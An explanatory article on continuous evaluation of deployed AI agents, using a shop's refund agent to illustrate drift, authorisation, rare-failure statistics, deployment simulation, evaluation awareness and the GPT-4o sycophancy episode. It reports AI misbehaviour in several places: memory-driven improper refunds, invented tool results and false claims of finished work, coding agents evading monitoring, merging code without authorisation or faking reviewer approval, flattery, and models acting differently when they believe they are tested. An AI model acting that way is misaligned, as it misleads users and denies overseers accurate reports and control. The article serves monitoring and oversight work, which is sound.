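# Continuous evaluation of deployed AI agents: detecting unapproved behaviour changes after launch

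## What can change in an agent after launch, and what counts as unapproved

Continuous evaluation of deployed AI agents means measuring an agent while people are using it, to find out whether it still behaves in the way its owners tested and accepted. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. An agent's operator, the organisation that configures and deploys it, normally tests it before launch. Those tests show how the agent behaves at one moment in a controlled setting, but both the agent and its setting keep changing afterwards.

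Evaluators look for drift and unauthorised actions. Drift is a lasting change in the distribution of an agent's behaviour relative to its baseline, the record of approved behaviour. An unauthorised action is a single action outside what the user, the operator and the applicable rules allowed. Other writers use different terms, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's common terminology as nascent.

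### The parts of an agent

An online shop might put an agent in charge of complaints. The agent can look up orders, read the shop's refund policy and refund a customer's card. If goods arrive damaged or late, the policy lets the agent offer a replacement, a voucher or a refund, whichever suits the case. It may refund up to $100 per order and must pass anything larger to staff.

The shop rents the agent's language model from a provider, a company that trains models and runs them on its own servers. The model works inside a harness, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation), the tools, the memory, the default settings and the permissions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.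 Replacing either one therefore gives the shop a different agent.

Suppose a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, finds that the courier delivered it four days ago, checks the policy, calls the refund tool with the order number and amount, receives a confirmation and replies to the customer. This sequence is one run, and its trace is the ordered record of inputs, tool calls, results, outputs and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, the agent's last message may promise a refund when the payment system has no record of one.

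A model's output varies from run to run, so the same complaint about the same kettle can end in a voucher on Monday and a refund on Tuesday. The baseline for this agent therefore has to include how often it gives refunds, how much it pays and how often it skips the order look-up, not just a list of right answers.

### Where change comes from

**Model weights.** The weights are the numbers set by training, and only the provider can change them. The shop sees only a model name. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind an existing model ID will stay the same and that any update will ship under a new ID. Its older aliases carry no such promise, and claude-sonnet-4-5 points to whichever dated snapshot is the most recent. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes auto-updated aliases that work similarly. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists three updates between June and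 October 2026 to the model behind chat-latest, which the company does not recommend for production use. A shop that builds on an alias has in effect approved every future model unseen. Pinning a fixed ID lets the shop refuse updates, but only until the provider retires the model and the shop has to choose a successor. Google, for example, released gemini-1.5-pro-001 on 24 May 2024 and retired it exactly a year later.

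**Serving hardware and software.** Anthropic says that parts of the system serving a model can change while the weights stay the same, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next piece of text). It describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor. It also tells customers who notice unexpected behaviour on a stable model ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

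A "minor" change may still affect an agent noticeably. Serving faults degraded Claude's answers for weeks in August and September 2025. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had weakened both models' understanding of images, and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. If the refund agent used one of those models to judge photographs of cracked kettles, its decisions may have shifted that day, probably for the better, though nobody at the shop had changed anything. Only the provider approves such a change and sees it directly. The shop learns of it from a notice, if there is one, or from the agent's behaviour.

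The shop has the most control over the **harness**, provided that it built the harness itself. Its engineers can keep every version of the prompt and require a second person to approve each edit. The shop has less control when the provider also runs the harness. In September 2026 OpenAI opened a public beta of its Agents API, in which the company manages the harness. This includes "context compaction", which condenses a long session so that it still fits into the text the model can work with. On 30 October OpenAI made compaction run in the background by default. The same release let developers replace an agent's whole list of tools in the middle of a session.

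**Connected tools and documents** often belong to someone else. Suppose the courier's tracking service starts to mark a parcel as late after two days instead of five. The agent then pays out more vouchers, even though its model, prompt and permissions haven't changed. The courier approved the change and had no reason to think about the agent. The shop could find the new tracking results by checking its traces.

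Some agents also write and keep their own tools, which nobody approves unless the operator has built a step for it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how an agent can keep reusing a flawed early tool in sensitive tasks as its library grows. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 pairs of similar tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless but might lead the agent to build a tool, and the second was security-sensitive, such as unpacking an archive with a malicious file path inside. Across eight models, agents handled the sensitive task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average.

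**Users' requests.** Say that 40% of complaints concern damaged goods and 60% concern late parcels, and that the agent refunds 60% of the damage complaints and 10% of the lateness complaints. Its overall refund rate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30%. Then the shop's courier gets careless, and damage rises to 70% of complaints. The rate becomes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. In general,

P(a) = Σₓ P(x) · P(a | x),

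where x is a kind of request and a is an action. Here P(x), the mix of requests, moved, while P(a | x), the agent's way of handling each kind, stayed put. Compare a month in which the mix holds steady and the agent starts refunding 90% of damage complaints. The overall rate is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%. The shop's refund bill looks much the same, but this time the agent has changed and the customers have not. The shop can see the mix of requests in its traces. Nobody approves what customers ask for; the most the shop can do is decide which requests the agent accepts.

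**Memory.** Many agents store notes about past runs and read them in later ones. These notes are probably the hardest source of change to govern, because the agent writes them during ordinary work. An operator can usually read them, but approving each one would require a reviewer who could predict its effect on the agent's behaviour.

Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent very similar to the refund agent for 100 rounds. It had memory of earlier cases and the ratings it received, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its conduct stayed stable and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the cause was an unreasonable refund that the agent had granted between rounds 50 and 60. The refund received a high rating, and afterwards the agent associated refunds with high ratings. In a separate test, the researchers wrote 40 case histories by hand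 and gave them to seven models as memories. In more than 60% of cases, leading models took the action that had scored well in the past, against the interests of the user or the business. With no memory, the rate was zero. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. The collapse at round 60 comes from one simulated history with a 2024 model, so it is evidence that memory can change an agent suddenly, but not of how often this happens.

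Stored notes can change an agent's behaviour even when they are unrelated to its task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's private habits, such as always picking the cheapest option, and then set them professional tasks where those habits were inappropriate. The share of task-critical settings in the tool calls that flipped to a worse value ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 across models, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The researchers had refined their 105 scenarios to provoke as much drift as possible, so these are worst cases, not rates to expect in use. They also found the weakness in real tools. Their scanner flagged 608 of 6,062 publicly listed tools as susceptible, and when they tried to induce drift, they succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

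Accurate notes can become inaccurate over time. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes much of this drift to repeated summarising, which loses a little information each time. *DriftGuard* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of change that a bad note can cause: in the tool an agent selects, in the arguments it passes, and in which calls it makes, in what order or for what purpose. For example, the refund agent could pay when it would have sent a replacement, pay $100 when it would have paid $60, or pay before looking up the order.

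### Drift and unauthorised actions

A reviewer could read every trace from the month in which refunds for damaged goods rose from 60% to 90% and find nothing wrong with any of them, because the policy allows a refund for any damaged item up to the limit. Yet the shop is paying refunds at a rate nobody chose. Drift is a property of many runs, so finding it means comparing frequencies with the baseline and testing statistically whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

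Suppose a customer wants a refund on a $160 order, which the agent should pass to a member of staff. Instead, the agent pays the customer $80 twice. The refund tool accepts both payments because it checks only that each is no more than $100. One double payment among that month's 10,000 runs doesn't noticeably change any average, but it still breaks the policy. Data on other runs can't establish that, so someone has to compare the trace with the rules and judge whether the agent had the authority to make the payments.

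The double payment might also be old behaviour. If the agent split refunds once in every 1,000 runs during its trial period and does so at the same rate today, it has not drifted, because the baseline contains the same fault. Drift and unauthorised actions can also occur together, as they did in the simulation by Shao and colleagues, where the agent began granting improper refunds.

### Three ways for a change to be unapproved

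Drift is an unapproved change when the people responsible for the agent did not review and accept it. This applies even if an operator welcomes the drift, for example because the agent has become faster or has stopped offering vouchers to people who don't want them.

The simplest unapproved change is an edit that nobody reviewed. For example, an employee might add a line to the system prompt telling the agent to keep customers happy whatever it takes, and refunds then rise. In May 2025, xAI reported an unauthorised edit to the prompt of its chatbot Grok. A good change log will usually reveal such edits.

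A reviewed edit can also cause an unapproved change. Suppose the shop shortens its prompt to save money, and two colleagues approve the new version. The edit removes a line that told the agent to suggest a replacement first, and refunds for damaged goods rise from 60% to 90% of cases. The rise is unapproved because neither colleague foresaw it when they approved the shorter prompt. A similar problem occurred on a much larger scale in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests and then flattered users.

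An agent's behaviour can also change while every file in the harness stays as the reviewers left it, for example because the agent's memory fills up or the courier gets careless. The change log is then empty, and the operator has no author to question.

On this definition, approval of an edit covers only the behaviour that the reviewers considered and accepted. No reviewer foresees every effect of an edit, so almost any update would bring some unapproved change. The operator can deal with this by deciding beforehand which measures matter and how far each may move. The shop might accept any refund rate for damaged goods between 55% and 65%. If the rate leaves that range, somebody investigates, then either reverses the change or accepts it and records a new baseline.

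### Where authority comes from

To say that an action was unauthorised, an evaluator needs to know who could have authorised it. The evaluator can look in four places: the user's request, the operator's policy, the scope of the agent's credentials, and any recorded approval.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges the parties in layers, from the human user through the operator, the main agent and its sub-agents down to the tools. It treats the human user as the source of legitimate authority and calls for a check at every tool call on whether the right party delegated that specific action. This suits an assistant that spends its user's own money. It fits the refund agent less well because the money belongs to the shop, so a customer's request can start a refund but can't authorise it.

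Requests often conflict with policy. A customer might ask for $150 when the policy limit is $100, or ask about a neighbour's order when the look-up tool can open any order in the database. Providers train models to rank conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command", which gives each instruction an authority level so that the model can resolve conflicts among OpenAI, the developer and the user. An evaluator can use the ranking to work out what the model should have done, then check the trace to see whether it did.

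Credentials, the digital keys that open the shop's systems to the agent, are the weakest evidence of the four. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a particular request, as happened with the two $80 payments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that the more general an interface is, the less safely anyone can infer authority from an operation being technically available. Engineers can narrow the gap. Bounded Agents, a system covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), keeps a history and a budget for each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. A similar check could block the second $80 payment if the shop had written a rule against it.

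Often nobody has written a rule that covers the case. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* gives the example of a user who tells an agent "Handle my travel" without setting a spending limit or saying whether it may buy non-refundable tickets. The refund agent has the same problem when the kettle was a gift, because the person complaining is not the person who paid and the policy doesn't mention gifts. An evaluator who finds that refund in a trace can't classify it until someone at the shop decides what the rule is.

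Recorded approvals fill some of these gaps. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns agents that act inside a user's account, argues that authorisation should be explicit, task-specific and revocable, with separate confirmation for irreversible money transfers. A staff member who approves one $150 refund in the shop's system meets that standard, but only for that refund. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI's Agents API has also offered an automatic review in which a model, rather than a person, approves or denies certain tool requests based on the conversation's intent and the risk. The shop would have to decide beforehand whether a model's approval counts.

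Approvals can also become outdated. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose order is authorised and then waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit. Software that treats the queued order as already approved will execute it without valid authorisation. Shajari concludes more broadly that authority can become inappropriate without any change to the agent. Suppose the shop discovers a wave of fraudulent complaints and suspends all automatic refunds, but nobody withdraws the agent's access to the payment system. Every refund the agent pays after the suspension is unauthorised, even though it is behaving just as it did at launch.

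## How evaluation on live traffic differs from regression testing before launch

Before the shop releases a new prompt for its refund agent or switches the agent to a new model, it can run a regression test, a fixed set of tasks with known good results that shows whether anything got worse. Once customers are using the new version, the shop can measure the agent on live traffic, which engineers call online evaluation. Both methods produce figures such as the share of damage complaints that end in a refund, but the figures can differ a lot because they describe different runs.

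### Chosen tasks and arriving requests

Engineers choose the inputs of a regression test. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the refund agent, a frustrated customer wants a refund, and the agent has to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. A working agent should pass nearly every task, so a drop in the score means something broke. Engineers can also give the old and new versions the same complaint about the same order. If the results differ consistently, the edit is the likely cause.

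Live traffic includes cases for which nobody has written down the right response, such as a kettle that was a gift, two complaints in one message, or a photograph of the wrong box. The shop has to grade a sample by hand, use a model judge (a language model that scores runs against written criteria), or rely on indirect signs such as repeat complaints. The expected answers in tests before launch can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the expected answer. On another benchmark, its score rose from 42% to 95% after staff fixed the grading and gave the model a less restrictive harness.

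Mistakes in a regression test cost the shop almost nothing, because the agent works on a copy of the payment system. In an online evaluation, the money has already left the account by the time anyone measures the mistake. But regression tests are poor at detecting changes that come without a release. If the courier relabels late parcels in March, February's test results are out of date, and the shop will see the effect only in its live traffic. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) makes a similar point about the servers that run agents. In production, "live traffic is itself the benchmark", because a version that passed on yesterday's workload may fail on today's.

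Evaluating live traffic also raises privacy issues, because the traces contain names, addresses and card disputes, whereas the customers in a test suite are usually invented. The shop needs a lawful reason to read the traces and may have to leave out some customers' traces. If it does, its figures will not cover those customers.

If a new version passes the regression test, the shop can conclude that it does no worse than the old one on the test tasks. Live measurement shows what the agent did in real use, for example that it refunded 63% of damage complaints last week, but the shop still has to work out whether the agent, the customers or the courier caused that result.

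### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

An agent's output varies, so passing a task once is weak evidence that it can do even that task reliably. An agent that succeeds three times in four will pass three attempts in a row 42% of the time. A few attempts are much more likely to miss a rare failure.

Suppose the agent passes n independent tests without a failure, and its true failure rate is p. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

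(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 50 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be about 6%, and after 3,000 it could still be one in 1,000. The agent that splits a refund once in every 1,000 runs would pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time, or 22% of the time if it did so once in every 2,000 runs.

| True failure rate | Clean tests needed to bring the upper bound down to this rate | Expected cases in 10,000 live runs | Expected cases in 10 million live runs |
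|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.001 | 1 |

Few operators will run 300,000 tests before each release, but a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs turns up about 100 times in 10 million live runs. This advantage depends heavily on volume. A model provider may handle 10 million runs in a short time, but the shop handles 10,000 a month, so the same behaviour would occur there about once every ten months. The operator must also detect the behaviour when it occurs. A detector that wrongly flags one acceptable run in 1,000 would raise about 10,000 false alarms in 10 million runs, making the 100 real cases hard to find.

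The 3/n bound also rests on two assumptions that test suites often break. The first is that the tests are independent, which 3,000 tests made by rewording 30 complaints are not. Anthropic warns that trials that share leftover files or limited memory can fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. The second is that the tests resemble live requests. If no test involves a gift, 3,000 clean results put no limit on how often the agent mishandles gifts.

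### Steps between the test suite and full release

Engineers can move gradually from chosen inputs to real ones in several ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers systems that learn by trial and error, gives a typical order: offline tests, stress tests in a simulator, replay, shadow running, release to a small group, and full release once the team has tested its monitoring and its ability to restore the old version. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) explains that teams go step by step because offline evaluation can't fully predict online behaviour.

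In a replay, the shop feeds last month's recorded complaints to the new version. The requests are real and no customer is affected. But if the new version asks a question the old one didn't, the recording contains no reply.

In shadow running, the new version receives each live customer complaint at the same time as the old version, but customers see only the old version's answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk clinical uses, where staff can check the recorded outputs for accuracy and safety without putting patients at risk. Shadow running works best for software that makes one decision at a time, and is harder with an agent. A shop can't let the shadow version use the refund tool, or customers would receive their money twice, so engineers have to simulate the tool's response. The customer's next message also replies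 to the old version, not the new one. A shadow run is therefore good evidence only up to the point where the versions diverge.

In a canary release, a small group of customers gets the new version first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes raising the group's share gradually while watching for regressions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests starting with 5–10% of traffic, watching it for 24 to 48 hours, and going back immediately if results get worse. For a shop with 10,000 runs a month, that is between 17 and 67 runs. Even if all 67 are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.5%, so this canary would probably expose an agent that refunds everybody and miss one that occasionally splits a refund. A small operator therefore needs to run its canary for weeks.

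A randomised comparison, or A/B test, randomly assigns each customer to the old or the new version of the agent. If the shop had released a new prompt in the month when the courier got careless, a comparison with the month before would have made the prompt look responsible for the extra refunds. With random groups in the same month, the extra damage affects both groups about equally, and the remaining difference comes from the prompt or from chance. Anthropic notes that such tests take days or weeks to give a clear result and cover only the changes that a team deploys. They don't detect an unannounced change on the provider's servers if both groups depend on those servers, because both groups drift together and the difference between them stays near zero.

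### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI has tried replay on a much larger scale. It calls the method Deployment Simulation and announced it in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the full method and results.

The researchers take recent conversations between users and the model now in service, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind the researchers want to track, a grader model (GPT-5 Thinking) uses a fixed grading prompt to measure how often it occurs, and that rate is the forecast. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the observed rates with the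 forecasts.

They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned disallowed content and sensitive conversations: harassment, hate, extremism, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, graphic violence, help with violent wrongdoing, help with non-violent wrongdoing, unsafe help with self-harm, reinforcement of delusions, and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine concerned the model's honesty and conduct:

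- presenting invented facts as true
- concealing uncertainty
- misstating or inventing tool results
- claiming to have finished work that it hadn't
- claiming to be working in the background
- claiming first-hand experience of the physical world
- asking for needless confirmation
- stating in its reasoning that it is in an evaluation
- "calculator hacking", which means using a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search

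The data came from about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations with four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with employees or with enterprise and API customers, and conversations with attached files. If the shop also excluded conversations with attached files, its replay would contain no photographs of broken goods.

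One comparison tested simulation against OpenAI's existing method, which uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the content categories, giving 27 cases over three model changes. The production rate changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 of those cases. Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all tracked categories, simulation was right for 84% of changes that large. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in extremism. All four models had an unsafe-answer rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, but the production rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. A small set of hard prompts can easily miss changes at such low rates.

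The 92% figure is less useful before a release than it looks, because nobody knows yet which rates will change by 1.5-fold. Across all 27 cases, simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20, and the challenging prompts did so in 16.

The median forecast rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat simply assuming that each rate stays where it was under the previous model. The GPT-5.4 results didn't support this, as simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, simulation had the smaller error in 8. The final forecasts did not strictly come before the release, because the researchers improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, though before they looked at the outcomes. Simulation seems most valuable when the new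 model differs a lot from the old one. If they are similar, the old model's rates may be just as good a forecast.

The only new misbehaviour that the researchers know of from this period was calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. Their audit later found it in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, so running the audit before release would have caught it. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because it covers only one fairly common behaviour. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking, with 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies predicted and 35.2 found in production.

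To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the production rates, but theirs did not. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without these differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The imperfect simulation of the production system, which engineers can improve, was therefore a bigger problem than the use of older conversations.

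In the same data, the rate for the median category varied more while a single model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to system prompts may explain part of this variation. Whatever the cause, a baseline from a single week could be misleading.

Simulation can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing at all in a million replays. The limit also depends on how many cases an auditor needs to see to notice a pattern. For production traffic from GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour once it had occurred ten times. To be confident of seeing ten cases, they needed an expected count of 20, rather than the three used in the 3/n bound. With about 700,000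 conversations, the lowest rate they could reliably detect was therefore about 0.003%.

Agents with tools are the hardest case. A run can involve hundreds of tool calls, whose results depend on files and databases that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the researchers want to forecast, so they had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs that OpenAI employees had made with Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only versions of network services.

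A model then picked which continuation was real from pairs of one real and one simulated. Without the extra information, it picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all of it, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own earlier runs, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

Simulation is easiest when a model replays its own runs, because it will probably make similar tool calls. When a new model takes a different path, the original run helps the simulator less, and evaluators most need to see those cases. For GPT-5.5, Williams and colleagues give forecasts but no later production rates to check them against. They also chose runs for which they had the complete state of the code. To do the same, the shop would need to keep the orders, tracking results and refund policy as they stood when each complaint arrived.

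### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors usually have no access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 of these conversations at random, had five newer OpenAI models write the final reply, and compared the rates of 19 categories of misbehaviour with those in production.

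The forecasts were rough but informative. About 95% fell within a factor of eleven of the production rate, for behaviours whose frequencies span four orders of magnitude. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a similar rate to production, although people wrote those conversations before the model existed. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the mean error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent production data. Testing on WildChat identified the better of two models in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

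These results support using WildChat to check behaviour in ordinary chat, but not in agentic tasks. Six of the categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, relate most closely to agentic tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. An auditor would learn little from these conversations about how the refund agent uses a payment tool.

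Auditors also lack the model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned conduct only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. A grader who can't see the reasoning may have no sign that the model was unsure.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the refund agent realises that "Jane Doe" and order 12345 are invented and behaves more carefully as a result, the shop's test results will not show how the agent behaves with real customers.

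Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each company's family did best. These scores measure how well a model can recognise tests when asked, not how often it thinks about them unprompted.

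Models also mention being tested without being prompted. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of samples in which o3 stated awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stretch of training aimed at capabilities. Written reasoning can understate the problem, as Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 does not always verbalise its awareness.

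For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's auditors also looked for awareness of being tested in the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites their finding that internal evidence linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much these choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap because readers can't correct the test results without that information.

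Evidence about how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes mostly from experiments that change what the model believes or is told. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic researchers suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it tentative.

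Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in production. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it substantially. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. This may fit with peralice's result, since a line about measuring "agent behaviour" hints at the purpose as well as revealing the test, but the models and tasks differ too much to be sure.

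An evaluator therefore can't just subtract a fixed amount from a good test score, and sometimes the results are hardly usable. Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised them as tests and Anthropic didn't trust the model's behaviour to be representative.

Production conversations make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, because they lack the usual clues. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In its reasoning, it cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came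 from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

In this experiment, though, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. Before a real release, the candidate continues conversations that its predecessor began, and it might notice the difference. Li and colleagues found that how much a transcript looks like a test to other models depends on which model wrote it, and that the effect remained after they replaced the last nine messages. A new model may therefore show more awareness of being tested during a forecast than the 5.1% suggests.

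Live traffic avoids that problem but not every form of strategic behaviour. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of internal Codex conversations. These rates are low, but they include only reasoning that the models wrote down. A model that behaves well because it expects someone to read its traces may behave differently where it believes nobody keeps them. Online evaluation can't easily detect this because it covers only the traffic that the operator records.

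### What each can prevent and what each can find

The best argument for strong testing before launch is that it can prevent harm altogether. Online evaluation detects a failure after customers have suffered it, and some failures, such as a deleted database, are mostly beyond repair. Tests also let engineers create rare situations. The shop may wait a year for an organised fraud attempt, but it can stage 500 of them in an afternoon and change one line of the prompt between rounds. OpenAI promotes simulation but accepts this argument, saying that traditional evaluations cover rare but severe risks better.

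Live measurement is needed mainly because no team can think of every request or reproduce every condition. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overselling success in about 2% of them, and of evading monitoring in another 2% or so. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. A test suite could include such cases only if someone had thought of them, and it still couldn't show how often they happen in use. For an agent with months of accumulated memory, live traffic may also be the only setting where anyone observes it in its current state.

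Failures on live traffic can improve the regression tests. OpenAI built evaluations from incidents with a long-running model and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in production. The shop could do the same by adding the $160 order to its regression suite once it has found the double payment.

Neither kind of evaluation replaces limits on what the agent can do. If a failure is both very rare and very harmful, tests will probably miss it, and live measurement will detect it only after the harm is done. For example, a cap on the total refunded per order would stop split refunds no matter how rarely the agent attempts them.

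## Behaviour changes that passed testing and reached users

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of changes that passed their checks and then made a product worse for users. They describe three cases in enough detail to follow events almost day by day: new weights in GPT-4o, faulty servers behind Claude, and an altered harness in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The GPT-4o case involved a chatbot rather than an agent, but any of these problems could affect a business that rents the model behind its agent.

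### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models partly with reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely and others less. For the April update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

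OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly tested for harm by malicious users and did not measure flattery. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model at length before launch, said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease, and it decided to launch based on the results.

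*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a sharper internal disagreement, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the testers found the fault and OpenAI released the model anyway, so a new sycophancy test would be only part of the remedy.

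The A/B test was a poor way to settle the question. According to four employees, users in the test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI had trained the model on users' approval and then tested for the same thing, and a flattering model should do well on both. The shop would make the same mistake if it judged its refund agent by customer satisfaction, which probably rises with every improper refund.

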